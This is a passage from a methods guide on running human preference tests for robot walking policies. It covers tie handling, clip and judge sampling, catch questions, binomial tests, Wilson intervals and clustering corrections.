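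A good criterion explains the word without describing the new policy, as in "Twisted means that the shoulders and hips face in different directions". "Slower is better" is a poor criterion if the team already knows which policy is slower. To check a criterion, the team can give the instructions, without the clips, to a colleague who knows how the two policies differ. If the colleague can predict which policy will win, the team should measure the difference instead of asking raters about it.

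Technical terms are an exception, since most people cannot judge a canter without knowing what one is. ROOT's task description defines it as a three-beat gait and lists the order in which the legs move. A judge who applies that definition is checking a standard that existed before the policy did. A program can often check the same standard, and ROOT also counted how many of the robot's strides matched the pattern.

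### Forced choice, ties, sliders and ratings

The simplest answer format is forced choice, in which the judge must pick one clip. Most alternatives add information by allowing a tie or asking how strong the preference is. With a rating scale, the judge scores each clip instead of comparing them.

The most relevant evidence on comparing and rating comes from animated characters. In *To Rate or Not To Rate*, Wolfert, Girard and colleagues (2021) asked 130 people online to judge a speaking character whose gestures came from three learned models. Each participant both compared and rated the same material. To compare, they watched two videos and answered "In which video are the character's movements most human-like?" with left, right or equal. To rate, they answered "How human-like was the agent in this video?" on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "extremely". The two formats produced similar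 rankings of the videos. Comparisons were slightly faster and participants agreed more with each other when making them, and the researchers recommend them for small studies.

The rating task made it easier than usual to compare the videos, because participants had to play and rate both before they could go on to the next page. Agreement might be lower when people rate isolated clips one after another.

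Studies of other material agree on the main point:

- In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people judged how well captions fitted images. To put the two formats on an equal footing, the researchers converted each person's ratings into comparisons. Direct comparisons still agreed better, both between people and with the reference answers.
- *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) reports on expert judgements of aesthetic quality. The correlation between each expert's ranking and the group's ranged from 0.777 to 0.923 for comparisons and from 0.714 to 0.870 for scores.

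The trouble with ratings is that people evidently disagree about what a 5 is. In the second study, one expert's average score was 2.30 and another's was 3.65, and the share of scores at either end of the scale ranged from 10% to 81%. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) adds that the same person's scale can shift from one day to another, even after careful training. Asking which of two clips is better avoids this problem, because the judge doesn't need a fixed idea of what a 5 looks like.

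Some evidence favours ratings over comparisons. Kharyal and colleagues cite a study in which people training robots found ratings less effortful and succeeded more often with them. They also point out that a comparison cannot show that both clips are bad. If two robots both stumble, the one that stumbles slightly less can win every vote. A rating would reveal the problem, as would a "neither" option like the one judges had when comparing FB-CPR with TD3. Ratings also take less work when there are many methods. Comparing ROOT and its five rivals in every combination takes 15 pairings, but rating them takes six sets of scores.

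Teams that use ratings should understand the Likert scale, the usual tool for measuring attitudes. It is a set of related statements with which people agree or disagree, and the researcher adds up the answers. Many papers wrongly call a single question with five possible answers a Likert scale. Schrum and colleagues recommend five to nine answer options per statement and at least four statements, because errors in single answers tend to average out. They found that only 3 of 110 papers from four years of a leading human-robot interaction conference had both designed such scales correctly and tested them properly. Statements about how cautiously a robot walks might cover foot placement, reactions to obstacles, speed control and balance. One question may be enough for a simple, unambiguous quality, perhaps "twisted", but not for "trustworthy".

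A slider records both which clip a judge prefers and how strongly. The HOCALT judges moved one from −100, a strong preference for the left clip, to 100, a strong preference for the right, with 0 meaning no preference. Such graded answers can be valuable for training, and Kharyal and colleagues cite work in which they produced better reward functions than plain choices did. In a final test, however, they share some of the difficulty with ratings, since one judge may choose 40 and another 90 for the same strength of preference.

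Slider ratings also need careful reporting. Shi and colleagues give an overall "normalized preference score" of 59.6 without explaining the normalisation. If the score is an average on the slider's own scale, with positive numbers favouring HOCALT, the judges' preferences were extreme. HOCALT won 69.68% of the judgements, so even if every loss was negligible, its wins must have averaged at least 59.6 / 0.6968 = 85.5 out of 100. If the researchers instead converted the slider to a scale from 0 to 100, with 50 as neutral, the score corresponds to only about 19 on the original slider. The second reading seems more likely, but it implies a much weaker preference than the first.

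### What ties do to the win rate

Schrum and colleagues review the long-running argument over whether to offer a neutral answer, and leave the choice to the researcher's judgement. Omitting it forces people who see no difference to state a preference they don't have, but when it is offered, people may choose it to save themselves the effort of deciding.

A tie option is usually worth including when judges compare robot clips, because two gaits may look the same. Without one, judges who see no difference have to guess, and their guesses split about evenly if nothing else sways them. This moves the win rate towards 50%, and the team cannot tell whether the judges disagreed or saw no difference.

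Once there are ties, the win rate depends on what the researchers do with them. Let W be the number of judgements for the new method, L the number against it and T the number of ties. ROOT's researchers leave the ties out:

win rate = W / (W + L).

Shi and colleagues report the HOCALT result as 69.68% of all judgements and 80.4% of those that were not ties. Dividing 0.6968 by 0.804 gives 0.867, the share of judgements that were not ties, so about 13.3% were ties and 17.0% favoured teleoperation. The table also includes an imagined test in which most of the 100 judges see no difference.

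| Treatment of ties | Formula | HOCALT | 30 wins, 10 losses, 60 ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties stay in the total | W / (W + L + T) | 69.7% | 30% |
| Each tie counts as half a win | (W + T/2) / (W + L + T) | 76.3% | 60% |
| Ties drop out | W / (W + L) | 80.4% | 75% |

The middle row is roughly what a forced choice would have produced if the undecided judges had guessed. The three figures support the same conclusion for HOCALT, but not for the imagined test. There, "three quarters preferred the new gait" and "fewer than a third preferred the new gait" would both be accurate, if the first sentence also mentioned the 60 judges it leaves out.

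The team should choose which figure to report first based on the claim it wants to make. If it wants to say that most viewers notice an improvement, it should include ties in the total, because viewers who reported a tie noticed none. If it wants to say that people who see a difference tend to favour the new gait, it can leave ties out. It should choose before it sees the votes and always publish all three counts, so that readers can calculate either figure.

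Dropping ties matters most when the result is close. At the lower end of ROOT's range, 51% of the judgements that expressed a preference favoured ROOT. If a quarter of all answers had been "no clear distinction", only 38% of all answers would have favoured ROOT and 37% its rivals. With a slider, a judge who stops at 2 instead of 0 is recorded as having a preference but may have meant a tie, so researchers should decide in advance how wide a band around zero counts as a tie.

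Judges also differ in how readily they declare ties. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, one expert never declared a tie and another did in 25.7% of comparisons. Experts with more ties agreed less with the group, which the researchers take as a sign that too many ties hide real differences in quality. Alternatively, these experts may have found the differences harder to see. Either way, leaving out ties gives the most decisive judges more influence on the result, so it helps to check each judge's number of ties before settling on a single percentage.

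## Choosing the clips and the judges

A preference test samples both behaviour and people. If the team with the cautious four-legged robot shows 30 clips to 100 students, the clips have to represent all the walking that the team's method could produce, and the students have to represent everyone the claim is about. A large sample of one kind can't make up for a poor sample of the other. The team would learn nothing about rollouts it never showed by adding a thousand students, or about how older people would vote by adding a thousand clips.

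### Where a clip comes from

Every clip results from choices at several levels:

- the training run;
- the skill, if the policy has many;
- the starting state, meaning where and in what position the robot begins;
- the moment, meaning which seconds of the rollout the judges see.

A result generalises only across the sources of variation that the researchers sampled. Thirty clips of one skill from one training run, each with a different starting state, show how well that skill works from different starts, but not what the policy's other skills look like or what another training seed would have produced.

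Training runs are the most expensive level to sample and the most important for a claim about a method. Suppose the team's method produces a cautious walk from 60% of seeds and a shuffle from the rest. Clips of the walk win 90% of votes against the old policy, and clips of the shuffle win 30%. Averaged over seeds, the method's win rate is 66%. But if all 30 clips come from one run, the result will be near 90% or 30%, and adding clips from that run won't bring it closer to 66%. If the team instead takes six clips from each of five runs, there is only about a 9% chance that all five runs produce the same gait. Separate win rates for the five runs would also show that the method is unreliable, which is more useful to know than the average.

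Published tests often show judges clips from only a few training runs. *Hierarchical World Models as Visual Whole-Body Humanoid Controllers* trained each method three times per task but showed judges only two pairs of clips per task, so the judges cannot have seen every run. The Eureka-HF test used a single pair of videos, so judges saw only one run of each method. Training time is a real obstacle, since each further run of Puppeteer's upper policy would have taken days.

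One training run is enough if the claim is about one policy. A company that plans to install that policy on its robots doesn't need to know how policies trained from other seeds behave. Researchers should then write "this policy walks more cautiously" rather than "our method produces more cautious walking".

### Random draws, best clips and matched pairs

The simplest fair rule is to draw clips at random, as Yang and colleagues did with the skills learned with FoG and METRA. The draw should include rollouts in which the robot falls or stands still, since they are part of what the policy does.

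Hand-picking clips can make one policy look better than another when the two are equally good. Suppose an old and a new policy each walk well in 30% of their rollouts. The team takes one random rollout of the old policy but picks the best of five for the new one. The chance of at least one good rollout in five is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. If judges always choose a good clip over a bad one and otherwise split evenly, the new policy will win 77% of the votes on average.

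Picking the best of five rollouts for both policies is fairer, but it hides how often each policy fails. A policy that walks well in 90% of rollouts will almost certainly produce at least one good rollout in five. A policy that walks well in only 40% will do so 92% of the time, so the judges would hardly notice the difference. Picking the best rollout makes sense when the user would also select, like an animator who generates many movements and keeps one.

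Researchers can also select among training runs. In the FB-CPR test, the baseline for each task was the best of five TD3 runs. This selection raised the baseline's return, but the run with the highest return may not look the most natural.

Even random clips can differ in ways unrelated to the policies. If the old policy starts on a slope and the new one on flat ground, the votes will partly reflect the slope. Matched pairs avoid this by giving both policies the same task and starting state. *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions of Social Navigation* (2026) describes a study of this kind, in which people rated the competence of a robot with a human follower. Each participant saw the same ten scenarios twice, once with the robot's original behaviour and once with an altered version, with the 20 videos in random order.

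Skills that a robot has discovered for itself are harder to match, because the same list of numbers may send one policy north and another west. Random pairing was therefore a reasonable choice for FoG and METRA. Pairing skills that moved the robot in similar directions would also have been reasonable.

### When judges choose what to rate

Carefully sampling clips loses much of its value if the judges then choose which ones to judge, as happened in *Persistent Robot World Models* (Bardhan, Drozdik and colleagues, 2026). The paper studies a world model, a program that takes a robot's camera images and a series of actions and generates the video those actions should produce. Such videos deteriorate within seconds, and a bowl may turn into a blob. The researchers trained an existing model further to prevent this, then compared it with the original. The test compares video generators rather than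 policies, but its design would suit either.

Much of that design was good. Both models started from the same recorded scene and followed the same actions for about 11 seconds. Judges saw the two generated videos alongside the real recording, which gave them a standard. A shared slider controlled all three videos, so judges could stop at any frame and compare the same moment in each.

The judges were eight experts in computer vision, machine learning and robotics. They voted for the new model 174 times and for the original 43 times, a win rate of 80%. However, the researchers let them choose which videos to rate, to get high-quality answers.

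Letting judges choose which pairs to rate can change the result. Suppose objects dissolve in the original model's videos in half of the pairs, and the new model gets 95% of the votes on those pairs. In the other half, the two videos look alike and the votes split evenly. If judges rate pairs at random, the new model will get 72.5% of all votes. If they choose the pairs with dissolving objects three times as often as the others, perhaps because these are easier to judge, its share rises to 84%. If they instead choose the similar pairs three times as often, it falls to 61%.

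Bardhan and colleagues also compared the videos automatically, and the new model came closer to the real recording in about 98% of pairs. This makes it unlikely that self-selection reversed the result. But the automatic comparison used the same image measures as the training reward, so it is not fully independent evidence. The votes show that the experts favoured the new model on the videos they picked, but the 80% is not a reliable estimate for all the videos.

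The researchers report a p-value of 3.5 × 10⁻²⁰, the probability of a result at least this lopsided if every vote were a coin toss. This calculation treats the 217 votes as independent, although eight people cast them, and it cannot correct for the choice of videos. The experts agreed moderately, with a kappa of about 0.4, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

The team could easily have assigned the pairs at random, since the website already let judges skip broken videos and pairs they could not assess fairly. Skipping also changes the sample, so the team should report how often judges skipped and which pairs they skipped.

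### What the judges see

A clip has to be long enough to show the quality in question. Judges can notice a limp in ten seconds of walking, which contains several strides, but might miss it in the one or two seconds that Christiano and colleagues used for training. Both clips in a pair should also have the same length. This is difficult when one robot fails early, because judges can tell which robot fell if its video stops at the fall. The team could hold the last frame on the screen, as long as it does so for every clip. Bardhan and colleagues had the opposite problem, because some robots stopped moving when they had finished the task. The researchers told judges in the instructions that this was normal and asked them to consider the whole video anyway.

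The camera should have the same distance and angle in both clips and follow both robots in the same way. A camera that travels with the robot makes the robot's speed hard to see, and a view from above hides how high it lifts its feet, so judges may miss some failures. Bardhan and colleagues reduced this risk by showing three camera views at once, two from outside and one from the robot's wrist. In *A Causal Approach*, all videos were from above, and participants watched an example first to get used to the view.

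Clips should normally run at real speed, because playback speed can change the quality being judged. A walk in slow motion, for example, looks more careful. Sometimes a comparison requires an adjustment. In *Robots Learn Social Skills* (Yoon, Ko and colleagues, 2018), researchers trained a neural network on 52 hours of TED talks to produce gestures for a robot to make as it speaks a given text. They compared these with the human speakers' gestures, which they had sped up or slowed down to fit a synthetic voice. The human gestures may therefore have looked less natural than in the original talks.

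Yoon and colleagues showed all gestures as stick figures so that the body's appearance would not influence the ratings. This isolates movement well, but the ratings then apply to stick figures. The researchers also put the learned gestures on NAO, a small humanoid robot, where people might have judged them differently. When two policies control the same robot, the team can keep the robot's normal appearance and use the same floor, lighting and background for both.

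Judges may also favour one side of the screen. Suppose people who see no difference pick the left clip 60% of the time. A policy that always appears on the left would then win 60% of these votes without being any better. Random placement brings the expected figure back to 50%. With only a few pairs, chance can still put one policy on the left too often, so it is better to swap the sides of each pair for half of the judges.

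File names, captions and web addresses should not identify the methods. Bardhan and colleagues labelled only the real recording. Even with names hidden, someone who has watched the old policy for months will recognise its gait, which is the main reason not to use project members as judges.

### Video or a robot in the room

Researchers usually show people videos of simulated robots because they can't show them in person. They can show a physical robot either way, but people may judge it differently on video than in person.

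*Comparing Human Robot Interaction Scenarios Using Live and Video Based Methods* (Woods, Walters and colleagues, 2006) reports an early test of whether people judge a robot's approach the same way live and on video. A robot brought a television remote control to a seated person, approaching from the front, left or right. Fifteen people experienced the approaches live and also watched them on video with an actor in the chair. Half of the sessions began with the live version. About 58% of people preferred the same direction both times, and 85% had the same least favourite direction both times.

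These percentages need to be compared with the agreement expected by chance. The paper reports which direction 14 people preferred. Live, seven chose the right, six the left and one the front. The video totals were identical, but only eight people made the same choice both times. With these totals, we would expect 44% agreement even if each person's two choices were unrelated. For the least preferred direction, the agreement expected by chance is 74%, because nearly everyone disliked the frontal approach. So the video reproduced the group's result very well but was a poor guide to each person's live choice. That is encouraging for preference tests, which report group results, although 14 people is a very small sample. The researchers recommended video for developing and piloting live trials and did not regard it as a replacement.

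A more recent experiment gives some reason for caution about using video in place of a real robot. In *Unconscious and Intentional Human Motion Cues for Expressive Robot-Arm Motion Design*, Tashiro, Yonezawa and Yamazoe (2025) had ten people watch a robot arm move a game piece, and varied the arm's speed or the length of its pauses in one stage of the movement at a time. When people watched the real arm, a longer pause before lifting made it seem more intelligent, and a faster withdrawal made it seem more alive. When the same people watched on video, their ratings did not differ significantly on the general scales for human likeness, liveliness and intelligence, although a faster withdrawal still affected what they thought the arm intended.

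Tashiro and colleagues offer weak evidence for their conclusion that a robot's movement makes a stronger impression in person than on video. With six altered movements and seven measures, each session allows 42 comparisons, and about two of them would reach the usual 5% threshold by chance. Two reached it in the live session and one in the video session. Subtle differences in timing could plausibly get lost on video, but this experiment can't establish that they do.

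*Vid2Real HRI* (2024) describes a more practical approach: running a large test on video and then repeating part of it live. The videos showed a four-legged robot that needed help with a door, filmed from the point of view of the person it met. In one version it waited silently, and in another it asked for help. After 385 people had watched the videos online, 26 others encountered the real robot in two of the versions, and the results supported the online findings. The versions differed in obvious ways, such as whether the robot spoke, so we can't assume that a subtle difference in gait would carry over equally well.

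Larger comparisons have mostly found no difference, but they concern people who interact with robots. Plomin, Schweidler and Oehme studied a museum robot in the real world, in virtual reality and in a game-like version on a screen, and found that trust and engagement did not depend on the setting. In *Virtually the Same or Realistically Different?*, Esterwood, Guan and colleagues (2025) combined 34 studies to compare robots in the room with robots on screens or in virtual reality. They found no significant difference in how human the robot seemed, how strongly people felt its presence or how engaged they were. Results varied considerably between studies, so an average difference near zero may hide real effects in some situations. They also excluded studies in which nobody interacted with the robot, so their result is weak evidence about judges who only watch.

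Video is probably adequate for testing a claim about how a walk looks. If the claim is that people would rather share a corridor with the robot, at least some of the judges should share a corridor with it. *Framing Effects on Privacy Concerns about a Home Telepresence Robot* (2019) made a similar distinction and avoided using video for situations that normally require interaction.

The main practical advantage of video is that many people can take part, but researchers don't always recruit many. *Animation Techniques in Human-Robot Interaction User Studies* (2018) reviews 22 live studies and six video studies. The median number of participants was 23 for the live studies and 30 for the video studies. One video study recruited 273 people online, but the other five had only 129 participants in total.

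### Who should judge

The judges should be the people the claim is about. A team that claims hospital visitors will find its robot cautious should ask hospital visitors. Most teams use people who are easier to find, and each of these groups has its own drawbacks.

| Judges | Advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory colleagues | Available at once and familiar with the technical terms | They may recognise the new policy or want it to win |
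| Students | Easy to recruit in moderate numbers | Narrow range of age and education |
| Crowd workers (people paid to do small tasks online) | Fast, cheap and more varied | Inattentive answers and automated accounts |
| Experts | Can apply a technical standard | May notice things that nobody else would |
| Eventual users | The claim is about them | Hard to find, and may need more explanation |

There is little direct evidence on how much these groups differ when they judge robot movement. Woods and colleagues found no significant difference in preference by occupation among four secretaries, five students of artificial intelligence and six researchers, but with groups this small they would have detected only a very large difference.

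The evidence that individuals differ is better. ELSP's *Automatic estimation and evaluation of multi-objective human preferences for learning from demonstration* (2026), a publisher's news release, describes an experiment at the University of Massachusetts Lowell in which people taught a robot arm household tasks, such as putting a dish in a dishwasher. The arm then adjusted its movement to their preferences over several rounds. Preferences differed between people and between tasks, and people wanted the robot to move much more smoothly than they had moved themselves. Developers therefore can't assume that other people share their taste, or that a result for one task will hold for another.

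A single win rate can hide disagreement between judges. Suppose 20 judges each see ten pairs and the new policy wins 60% of the votes. Every judge may have chosen it six times, or 12 judges may have chosen it every time while the other eight always preferred the old walk. Teams can distinguish these cases if each judge sees several pairs and the results include a count for each judge.

Researchers usually recruit crowd workers when they want participants from outside the university. *Too good to be true* (2024), a study of how people respond to gifts from robots, notes that online recruitment is faster and cheaper and brings in a more diverse group, but also mentions concerns about results deteriorating over time and about sophisticated bots. Yoon and colleagues recruited participants for their gesture study through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdwork marketplace. The participants were between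 23 and 70 years old, but all except one lived in the United States. Gestures vary between cultures, so it would be too broad to conclude from this sample that people in general found the gestures natural.

Experts are worth recruiting when the question has a technical answer, such as whether a horse-like gait is really a canter. Bardhan and colleagues chose experts because they were likely to spot departures from the real recording. Expertise may be a disadvantage for a question like "Which robot walks more cautiously?", because an engineer might examine the foot placement instead of reacting to the whole machine, as a hospital visitor does.

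### Instructions, practice and consent

The procedure in *A Causal Approach* is a useful model for an online test. Participants gave consent and answered a few questions about themselves. They then read what the task was, how long it would take and what it paid, watched the example video, and began. The study required a desktop browser and was limited to adults in North America with normal or corrected vision and fluent English. These requirements are sensible, but they narrow the group to which the result applies.

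Instructions should explain the controls and the question without suggesting which clip should win. Bardhan and colleagues asked judges to look for objects that deform, disappear or jump around, which was close to describing the fault their method was meant to fix. This hint is easier to defend than one in a question about naturalness, because judges could check each object against the real recording. But judges probably gave that fault more attention than they would have without the hint.

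A practice pair lets judges learn the controls before their answers count. Its clips should not show either of the policies under test, or the judges may learn to recognise one of them. The team should also try the whole questionnaire on a few people who won't be in the final sample and ask them afterwards what they thought the question meant.

Watching robot videos carries little risk, but the judges are still research participants. Universities generally require a team to obtain ethics approval, or confirmation that the study is exempt, before recruiting anyone. The consent form should state what the judges will do, what data the team will keep and that the judges can stop at any time. It can do this without revealing which policy is new. Students need particular care because they may find it hard to refuse a lecturer who will mark their work, and they may try to give the answer the lecturer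 wants.

Pay should reflect how long the task actually takes. *A Causal Approach* reports paying $3 for about 15 minutes, or $12 an hour. Yoon and colleagues' questionnaire took about 40 minutes, long enough for attention to become a problem.

### Catch questions and exclusions

Some judges click without looking. If the left-right placement of the clips is random, this pulls the win rate towards 50%. Suppose 80% of attentive judges prefer the new policy, but 28% of all judges answer at random. The observed win rate will be 0.72 × 80% + 0.28 × 50%, or about 72%. Careless judges tend to weaken a real result rather than create a false one, but they can make a modest preference too small to detect.

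A catch question identifies inattentive judges by asking something with an obvious answer. For example, the team could show one robot walking and one standing still, and ask which one moved. The team should not ask which of two gaits is more natural and exclude anyone who disagrees with the researchers, because that removes the opinions the test is meant to collect.

Half of the judges who click at random will pass a single catch question with two options, so one question isn't enough. With three questions, only 12.5% of them will get every answer right. But if attentive judges get 5% of the questions wrong, requiring three correct answers will also exclude 14% of them. Asking five questions and allowing one mistake works better, because only 2% of attentive judges fail, though about 19% of random clickers pass.

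Teams can also repeat a pair later with the sides swapped. A judge who changes their answer on one close pair may be undecided, but one who picks the left clip every time is probably not watching. Woods and colleagues ran a similar check by repeating all three approach directions in a different order.

Yoon and colleagues recruited 64 people and screened out 18 (28%), leaving 46. They excluded people who failed attention checks, gave answers that were too vague, or gave opposite answers to two similar questions. They also reversed some rating scales at random, so that "natural" was sometimes at the high end and sometimes at the low end. Anyone who ticked the same column throughout would contradict themselves, but so might an attentive person who overlooked a reversal. Contradiction is therefore a less certain sign of carelessness than a failed attention check. Whether an answer is "too vague"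 is a matter of opinion, so the person who decides should not be able to see that participant's ratings.

The exclusions also upset the balance in the order of presentation. Participants saw gestures from five sources: the new method, the human speakers, a random selection, the gestures that accompanied the most similar text in the TED data, and a sequence that the researchers had designed by hand. The researchers had balanced the order with Latin squares, sets of orders in which each item appears equally often in each position, such as ABC, BCA and CAB for three items. After the exclusions, between six and nine of the remaining participants had seen each order.

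This imbalance probably did little harm. If undecided judges in a two-policy test choose the first clip 60% of the time, showing the new policy first to nine judges and second to six raises its expected win rate among undecided judges from 50% to 52%. A team can avoid even this small shift by replacing each excluded judge with a new one who sees the clips in the same order.

The lost answers could have a much larger effect. In a test with one vote per judge, the 46 remaining judges might split 30 to 16 in favour of the new policy, a win rate of 65%. If the 18 excluded judges had split 4 to 14, the win rate across all 64 judges would be 53%. Such an uneven split would suggest the excluded judges were not answering at random, and the team would need to find out why they disagreed with the others. Teams should fix their exclusion rules before they see any votes, and publish the result both with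 and without the excluded judges.

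## How much a given number of votes shows

Suppose seven of ten judges prefer the robot's new walk. Ten coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about a third of the time, so the team can't yet claim that people prefer the new walk. A significance test calculates how often chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as the one observed, and a confidence interval gives the range of win rates consistent with the votes. Both depend on the number of independent judgements, which is often much smaller than the number of answers the team collected.

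### The exact binomial test

The exact binomial test asks what would happen if every judgement were a fair coin toss. Ten tosses can come out in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely orders. One of these has ten wins for the new policy, and ten have nine, because the single loss can fall in any of ten places. Nine or more wins therefore have a probability of 11/1,024, or 1.1%. Nine or more losses would have surprised the team just as much, so a two-sided test counts those orders as well:

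p = 22/1,024 = 0.021.

Ten votes can fall in 1,024 possible sequences. Of these, 120 have seven wins, 45 have eight, 10 have nine and 1 has ten, so 176 have at least seven. Doubling that for a two-sided test gives p = 352/1,024 = 0.34 for a result of seven wins in ten.

Researchers usually call a result significant if p is below 0.05. By that standard, nine wins in ten judgements are significant, but eight are not (p = 0.11). With 20 judgements, 15 wins are just enough (p = 0.041), and 14 are not (p = 0.12). If researchers leave out ties, the total includes only the remaining judgements.

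A large p-value does not show that two policies look equally good. Seven votes out of ten for the new walk is the most likely result if 70% of all viewers prefer it, but it would not be surprising if viewers were evenly split. An interval for the share of viewers who prefer the new walk makes this uncertainty easier to see.

### The Wilson interval

The true win rate is the one a team would get from an unlimited number of judgements of the same kind. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that should include the true win rate in 95% of tests.

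To build the interval, try out every possible true win rate p. In a test with n judgements, the observed share p̂ varies around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), and it lands within 1.96 standard deviations about 95% of the time. So keep every p for which

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

and discard the rest. For nine of ten, a true rate of 59.6% just survives. Its standard deviation is 15.5 points, 1.96 times that is 30.4, and the observed 90% lies 30.4 points away. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation, and its two solutions are the ends of the Wilson interval:

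(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For nine votes out of ten (p̂ = 0.9, n = 10), the 95% Wilson interval is (1.092 ± 0.267)/1.384, or 60% to 98%. Seven of ten gives 40% to 89%, which includes 50%, or no preference. Fifteen of 20 gives 53% to 89%, so the true preference could be very small even when the result is significant.

The more familiar textbook interval puts p̂ instead of p into the standard deviation. For nine of ten it runs from 71% to an impossible 109%, and for ten of ten it shrinks to a single point. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often this interval contains the true value. If that value is 50%, the supposed 95% interval contains it 89.1% of the time with 10 judgements, 95.1% with 17 and only 91.9% with 40. For samples of up to 40 they recommend the Wilson interval or the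 similar Jeffreys interval, which gives 62% to 99% for nine of ten. For larger samples they suggest a shortcut that amounts to adding two wins and two losses before applying the textbook formula. For 70 wins in 100 this gives 60% to 78%, the same as the Wilson interval.

Brown and colleagues advise against the Clopper-Pearson interval, often called "exact", because it is usually wider than necessary. For nine votes out of ten, it runs from 55.5% to 99.7%. However, the Wilson interval can contain the true rate less than 85% of the time when that rate is very close to 0 or 100%.

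Robotics papers already use the Wilson interval for success rates. *VoLo* (2026), on robots that handle objects in long tasks, reports it for 42 trials per system. One system succeeded in six of its 42 trials (14.3%), which gives an interval of 7% to 28%. The paper justifies the choice by saying that this result breaks a rule of thumb, which requires n × p̂ × (1 − p̂) to be at least 5. The result actually meets the rule, since 42 × 0.143 × 0.857 is just over 5. The Wilson interval is still a sound choice, because meeting such a rule does little to ensure that the textbook interval is reliable. Forty judgements with a true rate of 50% meet this one easily, yet the textbook interval still contains the true rate less often than its stated confidence level.

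The Wilson interval and the exact test can disagree near the significance threshold. For nine wins in 11, the interval starts at 52%, just above an even split, but the test gives p = 0.065. The team should therefore choose between them before it sees the votes.

### The two readings of FoG's percentages

Yang and colleagues had ten participants and ten pairs of clips, so their percentages could be out of ten judgements or out of 100. They write that participants picked FoG as more "twisted" 90% of the time, which suggests a share of all judgements. But for Puppet they write that 70% of participants found FoG's posture more "running", which suggests a share of people. The figure's caption uses "of the time" for both.

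| | "Twisted": 90% for FoG | "Running": 70% for FoG |
|---|---|---|
| Ten judgements | p = 0.021, interval 60% to 98% | p = 0.34, interval 40% to 89% |
| 100 independent judgements | p = 3 × 10⁻¹⁷, interval 83% to 94% | p = 0.00008, interval 60% to 78% |

The "twisted" result is significant on either reading, but if there were only ten judgements, FoG's true win rate could be anywhere from three times in five to nearly always. The reading matters more for "running", where seven people in ten would be no real evidence that FoG's puppet looks more like a runner, but 70 judgements in 100 could be strong evidence.

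Both published percentages are multiples of ten, which hints at the smaller sample. Ten judgements can only give multiples of ten, while 100 could also have given results such as 87% or 93%. The researchers may have rounded the percentages, but it is safer to assume ten judgements.

### Judgements that share a judge

The second row of the table assumes 100 independent judgements, but ten people would have made ten each. If one of them thinks any bent knee is a twist, that opinion affects ten answers. Judgements that share a source are called clustered, and they carry less information than the same number from separate people.

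How much less depends on ρ, the correlation between two answers from the same judge. If ρ = 0, judges differ only by chance. If ρ = 1, each judge gives the same answer every time, so that nine further answers add nothing to the first. When each judge gives m answers, clustering multiplies the variance of the win rate by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With ten answers from each judge and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The 100 judgements give about as much information as 100/3.7 ≈ 27 independent ones. At an overall win rate of 70%, ρ = 0.3 means the judges' personal win rates have a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points.

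With 27 effective judgements, FoG's interval for "twisted" would widen to 73–97% and its interval for "running" to 51–84%. The "twisted" interval would still be clearly above 50%, but the "running" interval would include 50% if ρ were 0.36.

The value 0.3 is only an assumption, but a team can estimate the design effect from its own votes. For example, ten judges who each vote ten times might choose the new policy 10, 10, 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 4, 4 and 2 times, a total of 70. The squared differences between these counts and their average of 7 add up to 76. The square root of 76, divided by the 100 judgements, is 0.087, so the standard error is 8.7 percentage points. The formula for independent votes, √(0.7 × 0.3/100), gives only 4.6 points. Squaring the ratio of the two standard errors gives a design effect of 3.6.

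Ten judges are too few to estimate this spread precisely. A simple safeguard is to run a t-test on the ten personal win rates, with each judge as one data point, because a t-test allows for uncertainty in the spread. Here it gives p = 0.06, compared with p = 0.00008 when we treated the same 70 votes as independent.

The correction can also greatly increase a published p-value without overturning the result. The eight experts who compared Bardhan and colleagues' video generators cast 217 votes, about 27 each. At ρ = 0.3, these are equivalent to about 25 independent votes. The p-value for the 80% win rate would then rise from 3.5 × 10⁻²⁰ to roughly 0.003, and somewhat higher after allowing for the small number of experts. Clustering by judge hardly matters when judges are nearly unanimous. In *Hierarchical World Models as Visual Whole-Body Humanoid Controllers*, for example, almost none of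 the answers favoured the baseline, so the students who judged it could not have differed much.

### Judgements that share a clip or a training run

Clips cause clustering too. If the new robot happens to stumble in one pair, most judges will vote against it there, and their votes all reflect the same stumble. When every judge sees every pair, the design effect has a term for each source:

design effect = 1 + (pairs − 1) × ρ(judge) + (judges − 1) × ρ(pair).

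If ten judges each judge the same ten pairs, with ρ(judge) = 0.3 and ρ(pair) = 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 2.7 + 1.8 = 5.5, so the 100 judgements give as much information as about 18 independent ones. FoG's "running" interval would then extend from 47% to 86%.

Recruiting more judges does little to make up for having few clips. If 1,000 people judged the same ten pairs, their 10,000 answers would be worth about 49 independent ones, and adding more people could never raise this above 10/0.2 = 50. With a single pair, as in the Eureka-HF test, the limit would be 1/0.2 = 5. This limit applies to claims about the policies in general. If the team only wants to know which of two particular clips people prefer, it can ignore the clustering by clip.

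The number of training runs limits the effective number of judgements in the same way. In the earlier example, the method's clips win 90% of votes for 60% of its seeds and 30% for the rest, or 66% on average. The variance between runs is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.086, and the total variance of a single vote is 0.66 × 0.34 = 0.224, so ρ(run) is 0.086/0.224, or about 0.39. If the team spreads 100 judgements evenly over five runs, the design effect is about 8.3 before allowing for judges and clips, which leaves 12 effective judgements. With three runs, the limit is about 8, however many votes the team collects.

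Yang and colleagues do not say which of their three runs supplied the ten skills. If all of FoG's skills came from one run, the votes cannot show how often FoG's training produces a twisted humanoid.

### Models that allow for clustering

A mixed-effects logistic model handles all these sources at once. For each judgement, P is the probability that the judge picks the new policy, and the model assumes that

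log(P / (1 − P)) = b + judge + pair + run.

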